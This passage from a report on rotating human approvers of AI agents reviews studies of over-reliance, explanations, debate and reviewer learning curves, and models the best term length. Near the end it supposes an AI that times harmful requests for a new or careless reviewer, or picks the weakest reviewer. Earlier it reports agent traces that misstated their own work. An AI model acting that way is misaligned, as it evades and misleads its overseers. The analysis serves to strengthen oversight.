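People can also resist advice because they believe they know the subject, whether or not they do. Wolczynski and colleagues examined this in an online experiment on personal finance, with 455 people in the final analysis. Each person made eight decisions, such as choosing a credit card, and could change their choice after seeing advice from an AI. One group got advice every time. For the other group, the AI abstained from advising on two decisions.

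The researchers classed the 30% of participants who rated their own financial skill highest as perceived experts. They measured acceptance on the last two decisions, when everyone got advice to switch options. Among people who had received advice every time, perceived experts accepted 38.2% of these recommendations and the others 73.4%. The gap remained after the researchers controlled for how good each person's first choice was and how confident they were in it.

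When the AI had sometimes abstained, people who considered themselves experts accepted more of its advice (53.3%) and the others accepted slightly less (68.1%). People's ratings of themselves predicted how they responded to abstention, but the accuracy of their first answers didn't when the researchers used it instead.

All the advice in the experiment was correct, so it did not test whether people resist bad advice. Not every refusal was a mistake either, because each question had two good options and a person who refused might already have chosen one of them. But the results show that unwillingness to defer is a poor sign of competence. A senior engineer who moves to an unfamiliar codebase may stay as confident as in the old job, without the knowledge that justified that confidence, and dismiss correct warnings. A capable newcomer who feels like a beginner may defer to an agent they were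 right to doubt.

### How much experience protects

Experience helps people reach a right answer and keep it. The eardrum study lets us roughly separate these two effects. On the photographs the AI got wrong, the most experienced doctors were right 56% of the time on their own and kept about 53% of those right answers, so they began and stayed right on about 30% of the photographs. Students were right 35% of the time on their own and kept about 42% of those answers, so they began and stayed right on about 15%.

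The students' figure would have risen to only about 18% if they had been as persistent as the doctors but known no more, and to about 23% if they had known as much as the doctors but been no more persistent. On these few photographs, experience protected people mainly by giving them a better first judgement. Telling inexperienced reviewers to be more sceptical would have closed only a small part of the gap.

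Accuracy under wrong advice can also be used to measure competence in the break-even rule, although low accuracy can reflect either not knowing the answer or deferring to the machine. In the mammography experiment, the inexperienced readers were 44% as accurate as the very experienced ones when the advice was wrong. In the eardrum study, students were 47% as accurate as the most experienced doctors, and doctors with up to five years of experience were 67% as accurate. Replacing a veteran with a near-beginner would therefore raise the catch rate only if the veteran's independence had fallen below roughly half of the near-beginner's, or below about two thirds of the replacement's if the replacement had some experience.

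Those ratios describe domain novices. Everyone in both experiments was new to the AI, and the groups differed only in their years of training and practice. Reviewers keep that experience when they move between teams, so a qualified system novice should lose much less.

How much experience reduces deference probably depends on whether the reviewer can form a first judgement about the item, and general experience doesn't guarantee that. In Dong and colleagues' study, a biology video placed the copying of DNA at the wrong stage of cell division. All 12 experts accepted the explanation as essentially correct, and one remarked that they didn't know enough biology to judge. The AI had flagged this error, but if it had missed it too, the experts' teaching experience would not have helped.

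## Can the AI's own explanations replace a reviewer's missing knowledge?

The main drawback of rotation is that a new reviewer can know too little to form a first judgement. The reviewer can ask the AI to explain what it has done, since it is always available and has just worked through files the reviewer has never seen. Explanations help when they make a mistake easy to see, but more often they make the reviewer more confident in the AI's answer, whether it is right or wrong.

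### Checking the work against its own description

Suppose an agent changes how an online shop calculates delivery charges. Its summary lists three places in the code where the calculation happens and describes the change to each. A newcomer who has never read this code knows it only from the summary. They check the three places, find that each change matches its description, and approve. But the agent missed a fourth place, which handles orders from abroad. Someone who had worked on the code for years would have known to look there.

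The newcomer read carefully and was willing to refuse, so they were highly independent. But they lacked competence, and the summary couldn't supply it because it had the same gap as the code. Asking the agent whether it had found every place might prompt a new search, but the newcomer couldn't tell whether that search was thorough. Judging the code before reading the summary would help only a reviewer who knew enough to judge it.

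Some explanations give a newcomer a way to check the AI's claims. If the agent supplies a test order from France, the newcomer can run it and compare the result with the shop's published price list. They can't make that comparison if the agent only writes a paragraph assuring them that the change covers all orders, even if the paragraph is true and well written.

Even an easy check helps only if the reviewer makes it. For *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched 12 employees of a technology firm use Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser and keeps a written trace of its steps. One participant asked for side dishes with a pizza. The trace listed three items in the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart held only two.

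### Twenty professionals and a hidden flaw

In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) gave 20 professionals at a large technology company the same agent and the same data-science task. The group included five each of designers, product managers, software engineers and data scientists. They had 30 minutes to build a model that predicts which employees will leave a company.

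According to the written instructions, the data didn't record who had left, so anyone building a model had to create a substitute for that information. Working on its own, the agent built the substitute from the same measurements it then used to make predictions, so the model was in effect predicting its own inputs. Its accuracy of around 90% or higher was therefore no evidence that it could predict who would leave.

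Fifteen participants handed in a notebook (a document combining code, results and commentary) that contained a trained model. Eleven of the 15 models had the flaw, and none of the participants who handed them in had noticed it.

The researchers classed eight participants as experts based on their self-rated skills. Five participants began by exploring the data and breaking the problem into parts, and four of them were experts. Nine participants, six of them novices, gave the finished work only a surface review. The four who challenged the agent's methods at the review stage were all experts.

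Two novices left the checking to the AI. One had several agents criticise each other's work, and the other asked the agent whether the prototype included everything on the list of required outputs. Both notebooks were complete but contained the flaw. Checking against the list could reveal a missing section, but not meaningless numbers within a section.

Expertise didn't reliably prevent the flaw either. The flaw appeared in four of the experts' six models and seven of the novices' nine, but the groups were too small for that difference to be meaningful. The experts did understand their own work better, scoring 51% on average when the researchers questioned them about it, compared with 22% for novices. Even so, three of the eight experts scored zero. Only two people, both data scientists, showed any awareness of the flaw.

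Close reading did not make up for a lack of subject knowledge. One designer kept reviewing the agent's output while admitting that they couldn't really spot problems. People who explored the data and broke the problem down learned more than those who reviewed superficially, but on average they completed only 18% of the required output, compared with 79% for the superficial reviewers. A new reviewer with a queue of approvals would feel the same pressure to skim.

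Ma and colleagues present their findings as ideas for larger studies to test. All the participants worked for one company, and the researchers chose a task they knew the agent would make mistakes on. The participants also had to produce the work, whereas an approver could have spent the whole half hour examining it.

The participants later reviewed someone else's flawed notebook without AI. More than half caught most of the errors visible in the text alone, but nobody noticed that one passage discussed what a negative relationship would mean when the figures showed almost no relationship. People seem to check a written account against what they already know much more readily than against the evidence beside it, and a newcomer has less knowledge to check it against.

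### What written reasons change

In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of adding reasons to an AI's answers. They asked 47 trained tutors and 48 people recruited online to judge whether a tutor had praised a student effectively, for example by crediting effort instead of talent. Each participant judged 20 responses under each of several conditions, with an AI that judged 16 of the 20 correctly. The table shows how often participants gave the wrong answer.

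| What participants saw | Tutors, AI wrong | Non-tutors, AI wrong | Tutors, AI right | Non-tutors, AI right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 51.6% | 53.6% | 25.1% | 22.3% |
| AI's answer only | 66.0% | 75.5% | 20.6% | 13.4% |
| AI's answer with written reasons | 75.0% | 79.7% | 15.6% | 11.5% |

Written reasons made both groups more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether or not it was correct, so under-reliance fell but over-reliance rose. Both effects were statistically reliable when the researchers compared all the conditions with written reasons to those without. Highlighting the relevant words in the tutor's response had no reliable effect on under-reliance or over-reliance.

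Written reasons barely changed overall accuracy and added over four seconds per item. Tutors were right 72.6% of the time with them and 70.3% without, and non-tutors 74.8% with them and 74.2% without. The gain came entirely from the four fifths of items where the AI was right, but written reasons made people less accurate on the rest, where the AI was wrong.

The tutors were harder to mislead, but probably not because they knew more. Without AI they were no more accurate than the non-tutors (70% compared with 71%). They were also 17 years younger on average, so the groups differed in more than training. The tutors may have resembled the confident people in Wolczynski and colleagues' finance experiment, who resisted advice because they felt like experts. With written reasons, over-reliance rose by nine points among the tutors and four among the non-tutors, and the gap between the groups was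 no longer statistically reliable.

In three of its four wrong answers in each condition, the AI judged good praise to be bad, so most over-reliance in this study meant rejecting good work. Only one item in each set tested the more dangerous mistake for approvals, which is accepting bad work because the AI has explained why it is good.

### Clearer displays and confident mistakes

A better layout might make long explanations easier to check. After the pizza study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tried three ways of summarising what the agent had done. Participants caught 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each layout was tested on different tasks, so the comparison is rough. But people who accepted a wrong answer often said they did so because the agent's process looked sensible. A sensible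 plan can still include a faulty step, which a flowchart shows less clearly than the overall plan.

The researchers then built a new display around the list of requirements, with links to the matching parts of the trace and to highlighted screenshots. Another 12 people judged eight finished web searches, four with the original display and four with the new one. Half of the agent's answers were wrong.

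Accuracy was 73% with the original display and 77% with the new one, too small a difference to count as an improvement. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers (54%) with each display, so the extra accuracy came entirely from rejecting fewer correct answers. Participants found errors faster with the new display, in about 230 seconds instead of 271.

Confidence rose most when participants accepted a wrong answer, which is where it did the most harm. In those cases, average confidence was 3.6 out of 7 with the original display and 4.8 with the new one. The comparison rests on 11 mistakes under each display and is only just statistically significant. A plausible cause is that the researchers filled in the new display from the agent's own trace, so participants were checking the agent's work against a tidier version of its own account. A requirement that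 the agent had wrongly recorded as met appeared with a green tick.

Misplaced confidence also appeared in a larger experiment. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people each use a coding agent to write six short Python functions. Two of the six contained a silent defect, a fault that the supplied tests didn't reveal. The instructions had warned that the tests covered only basic functions. Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 cases where they didn't, they rated their confidence in the finished code at four or five out of five.

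In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did more than run the required tests, but in 23 the extra check was generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code. One task was to add up a customer's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example wouldn't reveal the error, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero.

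Participants produced this kind of revealing evidence in 35 cases and recognised the fault in 30 of them. Interpreting a good test was therefore much easier than thinking of one. When an agent reports "all tests passed", the reviewer still has the harder task of knowing which test is missing.

Knowledge of programming seemed to help people fix silent defects. Self-rated beginners fixed 17% of them, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, while experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, so the exact figures are uncertain. If they are accurate, the beginners had about 30% of the advanced programmers' competence, so an advanced programmer would have to become very careless before a beginner caught as many faults.

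The less experienced participants weren't correspondingly less confident, so an organisation can't rely on new reviewers to report when a task is beyond them. Similarly, Ma and colleagues found that seven of their 12 novices had overstated how closely involved they were when working with agents, and none had understated it.

### The questions that newcomers don't ask

A good follow-up question can expose a gap in an explanation, but people who know less than the person explaining may be reluctant to ask it. Bennett and Hatfield studied this reluctance among junior auditors in a 2013 paper, which IFAC's *Research Insights* summarises. Every junior auditor in their preliminary survey recalled a meeting in which a client's manager seemed annoyed at being interrupted.

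In the main experiment, accounting students who had worked at least one busy season at an audit firm had to explain differences between a company's records and its customers' replies. They could choose whether to question the company's controller, the executive in charge of its accounts. According to UMass Isenberg, the business school where Bennett taught, a former chief financial officer and a recently retired accountant played the senior managers.

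When the controller was close to them in age and experience, 83% of the students went to ask questions, compared with only 35% when the controller was older and more experienced. The students who stayed away collected less evidence and reached poorer conclusions. They also tended to write up their work vaguely, which made it hard for a supervisor to see that anything was missing.

An AI has no age and shows no irritation, so its users might feel freer to ask it questions. The experiment gives some support for this, since 69% of students contacted the more experienced controller when they could do so by email, and a chat window is more like email than a meeting. But it made no difference whether the older controller tried to undermine the students' confidence, so the controller's manner wasn't what discouraged them from asking. If knowing less was enough to keep them quiet, some of that reluctance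 might carry over to an AI that seems to know more.

The result applies more directly to the people around the AI. A newcomer who doubts the agent's summary may need to ask a senior engineer who has worked with the system for years and wants the change shipped. If the newcomer writes "looks good" instead, the doubt goes unrecorded.

### When an explanation makes checking cheap

The best evidence in favour of explanations comes from a series of maze experiments. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that people decide how much to check by weighing the effort against the risk of being wrong, so an explanation should reduce over-reliance only if it makes checking much easier.

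Across five studies, 731 participants had to say which of four exits led out of a maze. An AI suggested an exit and was right about 80% of the time. Some people saw only the suggestion, while others also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the route passed through a wall.

The highlighted route made no clear difference in small and medium-sized mazes, which people could solve fairly easily themselves. It reduced over-reliance in the largest mazes, which were 50 by 50 squares. Describing the same route in words ("left, up, right") worked no better than giving no explanation, because following the directions took so much effort. People also relied less on wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

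In a further small test, the route turned blue after crossing a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong suggestion. But the researchers knew where each wrong route broke the rules and coloured it accordingly. Software that could spot such a mistake in an agent's work could usually block the action without asking a reviewer.

The mazes also suited newcomers unusually well. Everybody knows that a path can't go through a wall, and the researchers made sure that every wrong route visibly did. In the delivery example, a newcomer would see nothing wrong in the agent's summary, because the fault is in code that the summary leaves out. The maze results therefore apply best to approvals where the important facts can fit on a screen and mean the same to everyone, such as a list of the files that a command will delete. For those decisions, a good display could help a newcomer judge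 almost as well as a veteran.

### Hearing the case against

In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them. Each system may ask questions about the other's answer that the reviewer wouldn't know to ask. Researchers usually compare debate with a single AI adviser that argues for one answer, which may be wrong.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people to judge whether statements about COVID-19 were true. Half held mainstream views about the disease and half were sceptical. Each judge gave a first answer, questioned either one AI adviser or two opposing ones over three rounds, and then answered again. The AIs had reference sources and cited them. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with two opposing advisers and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with one.

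The single adviser was persuasive whether it was right or wrong. Judges who started with the wrong answer switched to the right one in 75% of sessions when the adviser was right, and those who started with the right answer gave it up in 51% of sessions when the adviser was wrong. Judges who started out unsure were especially easy to mislead. They abandoned 41% of their right answers after hearing one adviser, but only 12% after a debate. New reviewers are probably more like these unsure judges than the confident ones.

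In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used obscure topics in science and technology that their judges knew little about. About half the judges began with a false belief about the topic. Those who read a debate improved from 41.3% to 57.6%, while those who questioned a single adviser went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

This evidence for debate is weaker than it first appears. Random guessing between the two possible answers would be right half the time, and the debate group started below that, so it had more room to improve. With fewer than 100 people in each group, the nine-point difference in their final scores could be chance. Even after a debate, the judges were wrong more than 40% of the time. Combining several judges' votes and giving more weight to confident judges raised accuracy to 65.3%, but it requires more reviewers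 per decision.

Debate seems to work when the debaters know more than the judge and can point to evidence. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), the debaters could quote from a story that the judges hadn't read. With human debaters, judges were right 84% of the time, compared with 74% when they heard from one human adviser. With the AI systems of the time, debate gave no advantage: judges were right 78% of the time with debate and 80% with one adviser. Those systems quoted the story less than half as densely as the humans did and often repeated themselves.

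Carro and colleagues' review of earlier work supports the same conclusion. Debate hasn't consistently beaten letting judges answer on their own when the debaters have no extra information. Persuasive arguments can even help judges if the debaters have that information and argue against each other. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), which the review cites, found that selecting more persuasive arguments on both sides improved the judges' accuracy.

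In the delivery example, a second AI with access to the whole codebase could tell the newcomer about the fourth place, and the newcomer could confirm it by checking the code, without having known about it beforehand. But the second AI would have to find it first. In the experiments, the researchers had written both answers in advance, so each side knew what to argue about. Nobody gives an approver a list of possible faults that includes the real one. The novice in Ma and colleagues' study who had agents criticise each other still ended up with a meaningless model.

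Debate also takes time. Rahman and colleagues' sessions lasted about 11 minutes each, which is reasonable for a large code change or a plan but impossible for 50 permission prompts in a morning.

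## How long does a newcomer take to learn, and how long should a term be?

Newcomers have to learn on the job what they can't learn from the AI's explanations. At a large software company, they do most of that learning in about a year, while learning a new profession takes several. A term that is too short ends just as the reviewer's knowledge becomes useful, while one that is too long gives them time to grow lax.

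### A code reviewer's first year

*Characteristics of Useful Code Reviews* (Bosu, Greiler and Bird, 2015) studied about 1.5 million comments that reviewers at Microsoft made on proposed code changes in five projects. The researchers first asked seven developers to rate comments on their own code. The comments they rated useful had usually led the developer to change code within a line of the place the reviewer had marked. The researchers then trained a program to recognise useful comments from signs like this, and it classed about two thirds of the comments as useful.

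Comments from people in their first three months at the company were the least likely to be useful. The share of useful comments rose most over the first nine months and levelled off after about a year. In four of the projects it rose from 60–62% to 66–70%, and the fifth showed no steady trend.

Knowing the particular file made a much bigger difference, and this is the kind of knowledge that rotation mostly removes. When reviewers commented on a file for the first time, 32–37% of their comments were useful, compared with 65–71% for people who had reviewed it before. The share rose until someone had reviewed the file about five times, then stayed between 70% and 80%.

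A newcomer might complete five reviews in a week in a busy file but need a year in a quiet one, so newcomers learn faster when they handle more of the work. Yu and colleagues recommend capping each person's share of an agent's pull requests, which would slow that learning.

The figures somewhat understate how well newcomers review. The developers didn't count a question as useful if it only helped the reviewer understand the code, and people ask many such questions about unfamiliar files. An approver who asks why an agent removed a safety check is doing the job properly, even if there turns out to be a good reason. Colleagues may also ask people back to a file because they reviewed it well the first time. First-time reviewers' comments were useful half as often, but these reviewers wouldn't necessarily catch half as many faults.

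Bosu and colleagues also found that reviewers from outside the author's team wrote useful comments very slightly more often than the author's teammates did, though the outsiders may have been reviewing code they already knew. The finding still suggests that an organisation can bring in a reviewer from a neighbouring team without losing much, provided that person knows the files.

### Learning a profession and learning one workplace

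One study followed 231 American radiologists who read about 1.6 million screening mammograms between 1996 and 2005. Those without specialist training in breast imaging improved most in their first three years of practice, when the odds of a false alarm fell by 11–15% a year. In their first year they called back 33 women for every cancer they found, compared with 24 with three years of experience and 19 with 20 years. Radiologists who had completed a specialist fellowship had no learning curve after they started work, presumably because they had already done that learning under supervision.

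Early on, the radiologists began raising fewer false alarms, but the share of cancers they caught did not detectably change. New reviewers of AI work may likewise cause more trouble by rejecting harmless changes than by missing harmful ones.

*Radiographers supporting radiologists in the interpretation of screening mammography* reports a similar pattern among people from outside the profession. Fifteen Mexican radiographers, whose usual job is to take the images, spent six months learning to read them and then took a difficult test of 110 cases. The typical radiographer caught 73% of the cancers, about as many as American radiologists who had taken the same test, but raised a false alarm in about half of the cases without cancer. The middle half of the group caught between 47% and 87% of the cancers, so six months was enough for only some of them.

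Experience may improve judgement less than these results imply. *Accuracy of screening mammography interpretation by characteristics of radiologists* (2004) found no evidence that more experienced radiologists performed better overall. Experience may instead change how suspicious an image has to look before a radiologist acts on it. If so, some apparent learning is only a growing willingness to pass doubtful cases. In a person reviewing AI approvals, that would be hard to tell apart from habituation, because both lead to fewer refusals.

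The difference between knowing a profession and knowing one workplace is clearer in air traffic control. New controllers in the United States need roughly two to five years to certify, depending on the facility and their aptitude, according to the National Academies' *The Air Traffic Controller Workforce Imperative* (2025). Certified controllers who move to another facility have to train on the job and certify again, where the rules for keeping aircraft apart are the same but the runways and routes are different.

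This retraining takes up a lot of the system's capacity. The Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) *Air Traffic Controller Workforce Plan 2026* counts about 4,000 controllers in training in April 2026, about 1,000 of whom had already certified elsewhere. The FAA plans to count a trainee as a fraction of a certified controller when it measures a facility's staffing, and it wants to limit transfers that set off further rounds of training. An organisation that rotates AI approvers could count newcomers the same way, since a team of ten with four newcomers can't do the work of ten experienced reviewers.

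Surgeons also seem to perform less well when they change workplaces. *The Firm Specificity of Individual Performance* (Huckman and Pisano, 2006) argues from evidence on heart surgery that a person's performance depends partly on the organisation where they work. A senior engineer who transfers to another codebase should therefore expect to be worse at reviewing for a while, even though their general skill is unchanged.

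Related experience can help newcomers learn faster. In *Evaluating the effectiveness of abbreviated breast MRI (abMRI) interpretation training*, people who were used to reading mammograms but new to breast MRI had one day of training. They reached published benchmarks for MRI reading but didn't match experienced MRI readers, and they were still improving during the test.

### When all the new doctors start together

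Hospitals offer a natural experiment on newcomers, because many new doctors start together each year, in July in the United States and in August in England. If their inexperience harms patients, deaths should rise in those months. Researchers call such a rise the July effect.

On average, the July effect, a worsening of patient care when new trainee doctors start, is hard to find. In *Reassessing the July Effect*, Zogg, Metcalfe and colleagues reviewed 113 studies published over 30 years, 92 of which found no such effect. When they combined the 49 studies with usable data on deaths, they found that patients' odds of dying were 1% higher early in the training year than later, with a margin of uncertainty from 2% lower to 5% higher.

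An earlier review of 39 studies, *July effect* (2011) by Young and colleagues, concluded that deaths do increase, based on the larger and better-designed studies, which more often found a rise. But when Zogg and colleagues left out the weakest studies, the average hardly changed. According to *Early In-Hospital Mortality following Trainee Doctors' First Day at Work*, most of the American studies were also too small to detect a small difference in deaths, because they covered only one hospital or a few.

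The disagreement may come from averaging in patients who were at little risk of dying. Jena, Sun and Romley (2013) compared heart attack patients admitted in May with those admitted in July, at 98 hospitals with many trainees and 1,353 with few or none. Among the quarter of patients most likely to die, mortality at the hospitals with many trainees rose from 18.8% in May to 22.7% in July. Jena told The Boston Globe that there was no such rise at the other hospitals or among low-risk patients.

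If the other three quarters of the heart attack patients were unaffected, the rise across all of them would be only about one percentage point, and across a whole hospital it would be smaller still. In Harvard Medical School's *The July Effect*, Jena explains that a doctor's mistake rarely kills a typical patient, but a small error or slight delay can be devastating for someone severely ill.

Most of an AI agent's requests are like the low-risk patients, because approving them carelessly does no harm. An organisation could rotate its reviewers, see no increase in incidents for months, and wrongly conclude that the newcomers were as good as the people they replaced. It would have to test the newcomers on dangerous requests to find out how good they were.

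New doctors are also supervised, and Zogg told The Boston Globe that this and other safety nets prevent major harm. Four of the studies in the larger review found more near misses, medication errors or other unwanted events around the changeover, so new doctors probably make more mistakes but someone else often catches them. A person who works alone approving an agent's commands usually has nobody checking afterwards, so the hospital results are reassuring only about newcomers who work in supervised teams.

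### When the AI changes too

Reviewers of AI work have to keep learning because the AI keeps changing. An update can make a reviewer's knowledge of the agent outdated, but not their knowledge of the subject or the codebase.

Knowledge of an old version can even be worse than none. A reviewer who has learned that an agent never touches the payment settings may not check them in a new version that does, whereas a newcomer has no such expectation. When an organisation replaces its AI system, reviewers have to relearn part of the job, and long-serving ones lose some of their advantage over newcomers.

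### A model of term length

The model below uses invented numbers to show how learning and declining scrutiny together determine the best term length. As before, the catch rate is competence times independence, but both now change with *t*, the number of months since the reviewer took over.

competence = 0.80 − 0.40 × exp(−*t*/3)

The term exp(−*t*/3) starts at 1 and shrinks towards 0, so competence starts at 0.40 and rises towards 0.80, with the remaining gap shrinking by 63% every three months. Competence reaches 0.65 after three months, 0.75 after six and 0.79 after a year. New employees at Microsoft improved roughly this quickly, although they started much closer to their final level.

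independence = exp(−*kt*)

Independence starts at 1, and *k* sets how quickly it declines. If *k* is 0.02, a reviewer loses about 2% of their remaining independence each month and has 79% of it after a year. If *k* is 0.10, the loss is nearly 10% a month, and 30% remains after a year.

Multiplying the two gives the catch rate at any moment. To judge a whole term of *T* months, we add up the catch rate over the term and divide by its length:

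average catch rate = [0.80 × (1 − exp(−*kT*))/*k* − 0.40 × (1 − exp(−(*k* + 1/3)*T*))/(*k* + 1/3)] ÷ *T*

| Length of term | Average with slow decline (*k* = 0.02) | Average with fast decline (*k* = 0.10) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.46 | 0.44 |
| 3 months | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| 6 months | 0.59 | 0.46 |
| 12 months | 0.62 | 0.39 |
| 24 months | 0.59 | 0.26 |

The best term is about a year if a reviewer's scrutiny declines slowly and about four months if it declines fast. With slow decline, the catch rate climbs from 0.40 to a peak of 0.66 after six and a half months and then falls gradually. Replacing the reviewer at the peak would be too early, because the replacement would start again at 0.40. The best time is when the reviewer's current catch rate has fallen to their average for the term so far, because each extra month raises that average until then and lowers it afterwards.

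Most organisations won't know how fast their reviewers' scrutiny declines. In this model, a six-month term is a reasonable compromise because it comes within about three percentage points of the best result if the decline is slow and about one point if it is fast. A three-month term would fall about nine points short of the best result if the decline is slow, and a twelve-month term would fall about eight points short if it is fast.

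The only available estimate of *k* for AI approvals is very rough. It assumes that the 22% fall in line comments that Yu and colleagues measured took about six months, and that comments are a fair measure of independence. On those assumptions, *k* is about 0.04 and the best term is about eight months. Both assumptions are doubtful, because many reviewers were active for less than six months and better code would also attract fewer comments.

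The result also depends on how much newcomers know at the start. If their competence began at 0.60 instead of 0.40, the best term with slow decline would fall from about twelve months to eight, and the average catch rate would rise to 0.67. With fast decline, the best term would be only a few weeks. The model leaves out the time spent on handovers, which would make such short terms unattractive in practice.

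Slower learning could lengthen or shorten the best term, depending on how quickly reviewers lose independence. If learning took twice as long, the best term would lengthen to about 16 months with a slow decline in independence, because knowledge that takes longer to gain is worth keeping. With a fast decline, it would shorten to less than three months, because reviewers would lose independence faster than they gained competence.

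Frequent updates to the AI reduce the value of experience. Suppose that every three months an update lowers the competence of everyone who had learned the previous version by 0.10, and that they relearn at the usual rate. Experienced reviewers would then average 0.70 instead of 0.80, and a newcomer starting at 0.40 would be 57% as competent as an experienced reviewer instead of 50%. Replacing an experienced reviewer would lose less competence, but only because experienced reviewers would be worse than before.

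The model favors rotation by assuming that every newcomer starts out fully independent and eventually becomes competent. The National Academies estimate that only about 65–75% of new hires in air traffic control complete their training. Finally, *k* should include only a decline that lasts for months, not one that a break can reverse.

### Why the average can mislead

The averages assume that faulty items arrive evenly throughout the term. On that assumption, with slow decline and a twelve-month term, the reviewer would catch about 62 of every 100. That would fall to about 54 if half of the faulty items arrived in the reviewer's first month, and to 40 if all of them arrived on the first day.

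Such clusters can happen by chance, for example if a new reviewer starts in the same week as a major release. An AI trying to get a harmful request approved could also create one on purpose, by behaving well until the reviewer changed. It could easily notice the change, because the name on the approvals would be different and the new reviewer would ask more basic questions.

Longer terms make first days rarer, but they don't make newcomers more competent on those days. Year-long terms produce one first day a year, while month-long terms produce twelve. Fewer first days reduce the chance that a harmful request happens to arrive on one, but an AI that can wait could still hold its request until the next. Appointing people who know more when they start is more useful against such an AI. Raising a newcomer's initial competence from 0.40 to 0.60 would raise the first-day catch rate by half.

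If scrutiny declines fast, the lowest point comes at the end of the term instead. With *k* at 0.10, the reviewer catches fewer faults after about six months than on their first day, and only 24% by the end of a year. An AI trying to get a fault past the reviewer would then wait for them to grow careless. The term should therefore end before the catch rate drops below its starting level, which takes about six months if scrutiny declines fast but almost three years if it declines slowly.

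Whether to plan for the average quality of oversight or its lowest point depends on how much harm a single mistake can do. The average is a good guide if an agent writes routine code and most mistakes are easy to fix, but a high average over the year does not give enough protection if one approval could destroy the only copy of a database.

### Staggered terms

Suppose a team has twelve reviewers who each serve for a year. If the organisation replaces them all on 1 January, the whole team is in its first three months until the end of March, and nobody is new for the rest of the year. If it replaces one person each month, three of the twelve are always in their first three months. Newcomers average 25% of the team over the year in both cases, but staggering the replacements keeps that share constant.

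If terms are evenly staggered, the share of reviewers in their first three months is three divided by the term length in months. That is an eighth of the team with two-year terms and half with six-month terms. With three-month terms, every reviewer is that new, so the team has no experienced members even when terms are staggered.

In the slow-decline model, replacing all reviewers at once makes the team's catch rate swing between 0.40 and 0.66 over the year. Staggering the replacements keeps it close to 0.62, if work goes to reviewers at random. Both schedules have the same yearly average, but with staggering the reviewers are never all new in the same week.

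However, staggering also means there is always at least one newcomer. An agent that could choose its reviewer could send a harmful request to that person at any time of year and face a catch rate not much above 0.40. A team in a hurry might do the same if it knew which reviewer asks the fewest questions. The benefit of staggering therefore depends on preventing both the agent and the people who want its work approved from choosing the reviewer.

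Hospitals usually start a new group of trainees all at once. *Insights into temporal patterns of hospital patient safety* describes the concern that this disrupts established teams and abruptly lowers their average experience. It cites a study covering about a fifth of American hospitals over five years, in which the changeover brought longer stays and higher mortality. Young and colleagues suggested staggered start dates as one possible remedy, but according to Psychiatric News (2011), they warned that designing a good one would require better information about what causes the harm.

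Staggering terms helps small teams less. If two reviewers serve one-year terms that start six months apart, one of them is in their first three months for half of the year. With a single reviewer, every handover leaves a beginner to do all the reviewing. The organisation can still avoid changing the reviewer in the same week it updates the agent, so that the newcomer can ask a predecessor who knows how the current version behaves.

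## How can the cost of inexperience be reduced without giving up rotation?

A sensible schedule keeps a whole team from being new at once, but it doesn't make the newcomers more competent. An organisation can also choose replacements who already know the work, or give less experienced ones better information and easier decisions. Hospitals have tested one of these measures, the structured handover, on a large scale. The evidence for most of the others is indirect, and some are supported only by argument.

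### Rotating among people who already know the work

The simplest measure is to rotate approval duty within a qualified pool, a group of people who all know the subject and the system. This avoids most of the loss of competence. In the invented example from the first section, the slack veteran caught 48% of faulty items and the alert newcomer caught 45%. A replacement as alert as the newcomer, but with a competence of 0.75, would catch 0.75 × 0.90, or about 68%. The nearest real case is the rotation of American audit partners, where audit quality held steady when one experienced partner took over from another.

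Mitchell and colleagues recommend both rotation and expertise requirements. The two are compatible when the same qualified people move between tasks. For example, someone could approve an agent's changes for three months, then write code for the same project without AI for the next three. That person would get a break from approvals while keeping the knowledge needed to do them. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend regular unassisted work so that the organisation keeps people who understand the job well enough to oversee it. They base these recommendations on research on automation and did not test them.

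Sharing reviews among a pool gives each reviewer less practice. Bosu and colleagues found that reviewers' comments on a file improved until they had reviewed it about five times. Five people sharing the work equally get ten reviews each per year if a file changes 50 times, but only one each if it changes five times, so nobody learns it well. For parts of a codebase that rarely change, two people who alternate may therefore be better than five.

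### Handing over what the last reviewer knew

A departing reviewer can pass on some of what they know to a replacement who doesn't know the system. Hospitals have studied this closely, because important details can get lost when doctors hand over their patients at the end of a shift. The I-PASS programme gives these handovers a fixed structure. According to Harvard Medical School's *Improved hospital handoffs cut adverse events almost half*, the letters stand for illness severity, patient summary, action list, situational awareness (which includes planning for what might go wrong) and synthesis by the incoming doctor. In the last step, the incoming doctor restates the main points, so a misunderstanding can surface while the person who knows the patient is still there.

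Starmer, Landrigan and colleagues introduced I-PASS at nine children's hospitals and compared error rates before and after, across 10,740 admissions. *Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program* (2014) gives these results:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Medical errors per 100 admissions | 24.5 | 18.8 |
| Preventable harmful events per 100 admissions | 4.7 | 3.3 |
| Non-preventable harmful events per 100 admissions | 3.0 | 2.8 |
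| Minutes of spoken handover per patient | 2.4 | 2.5 |

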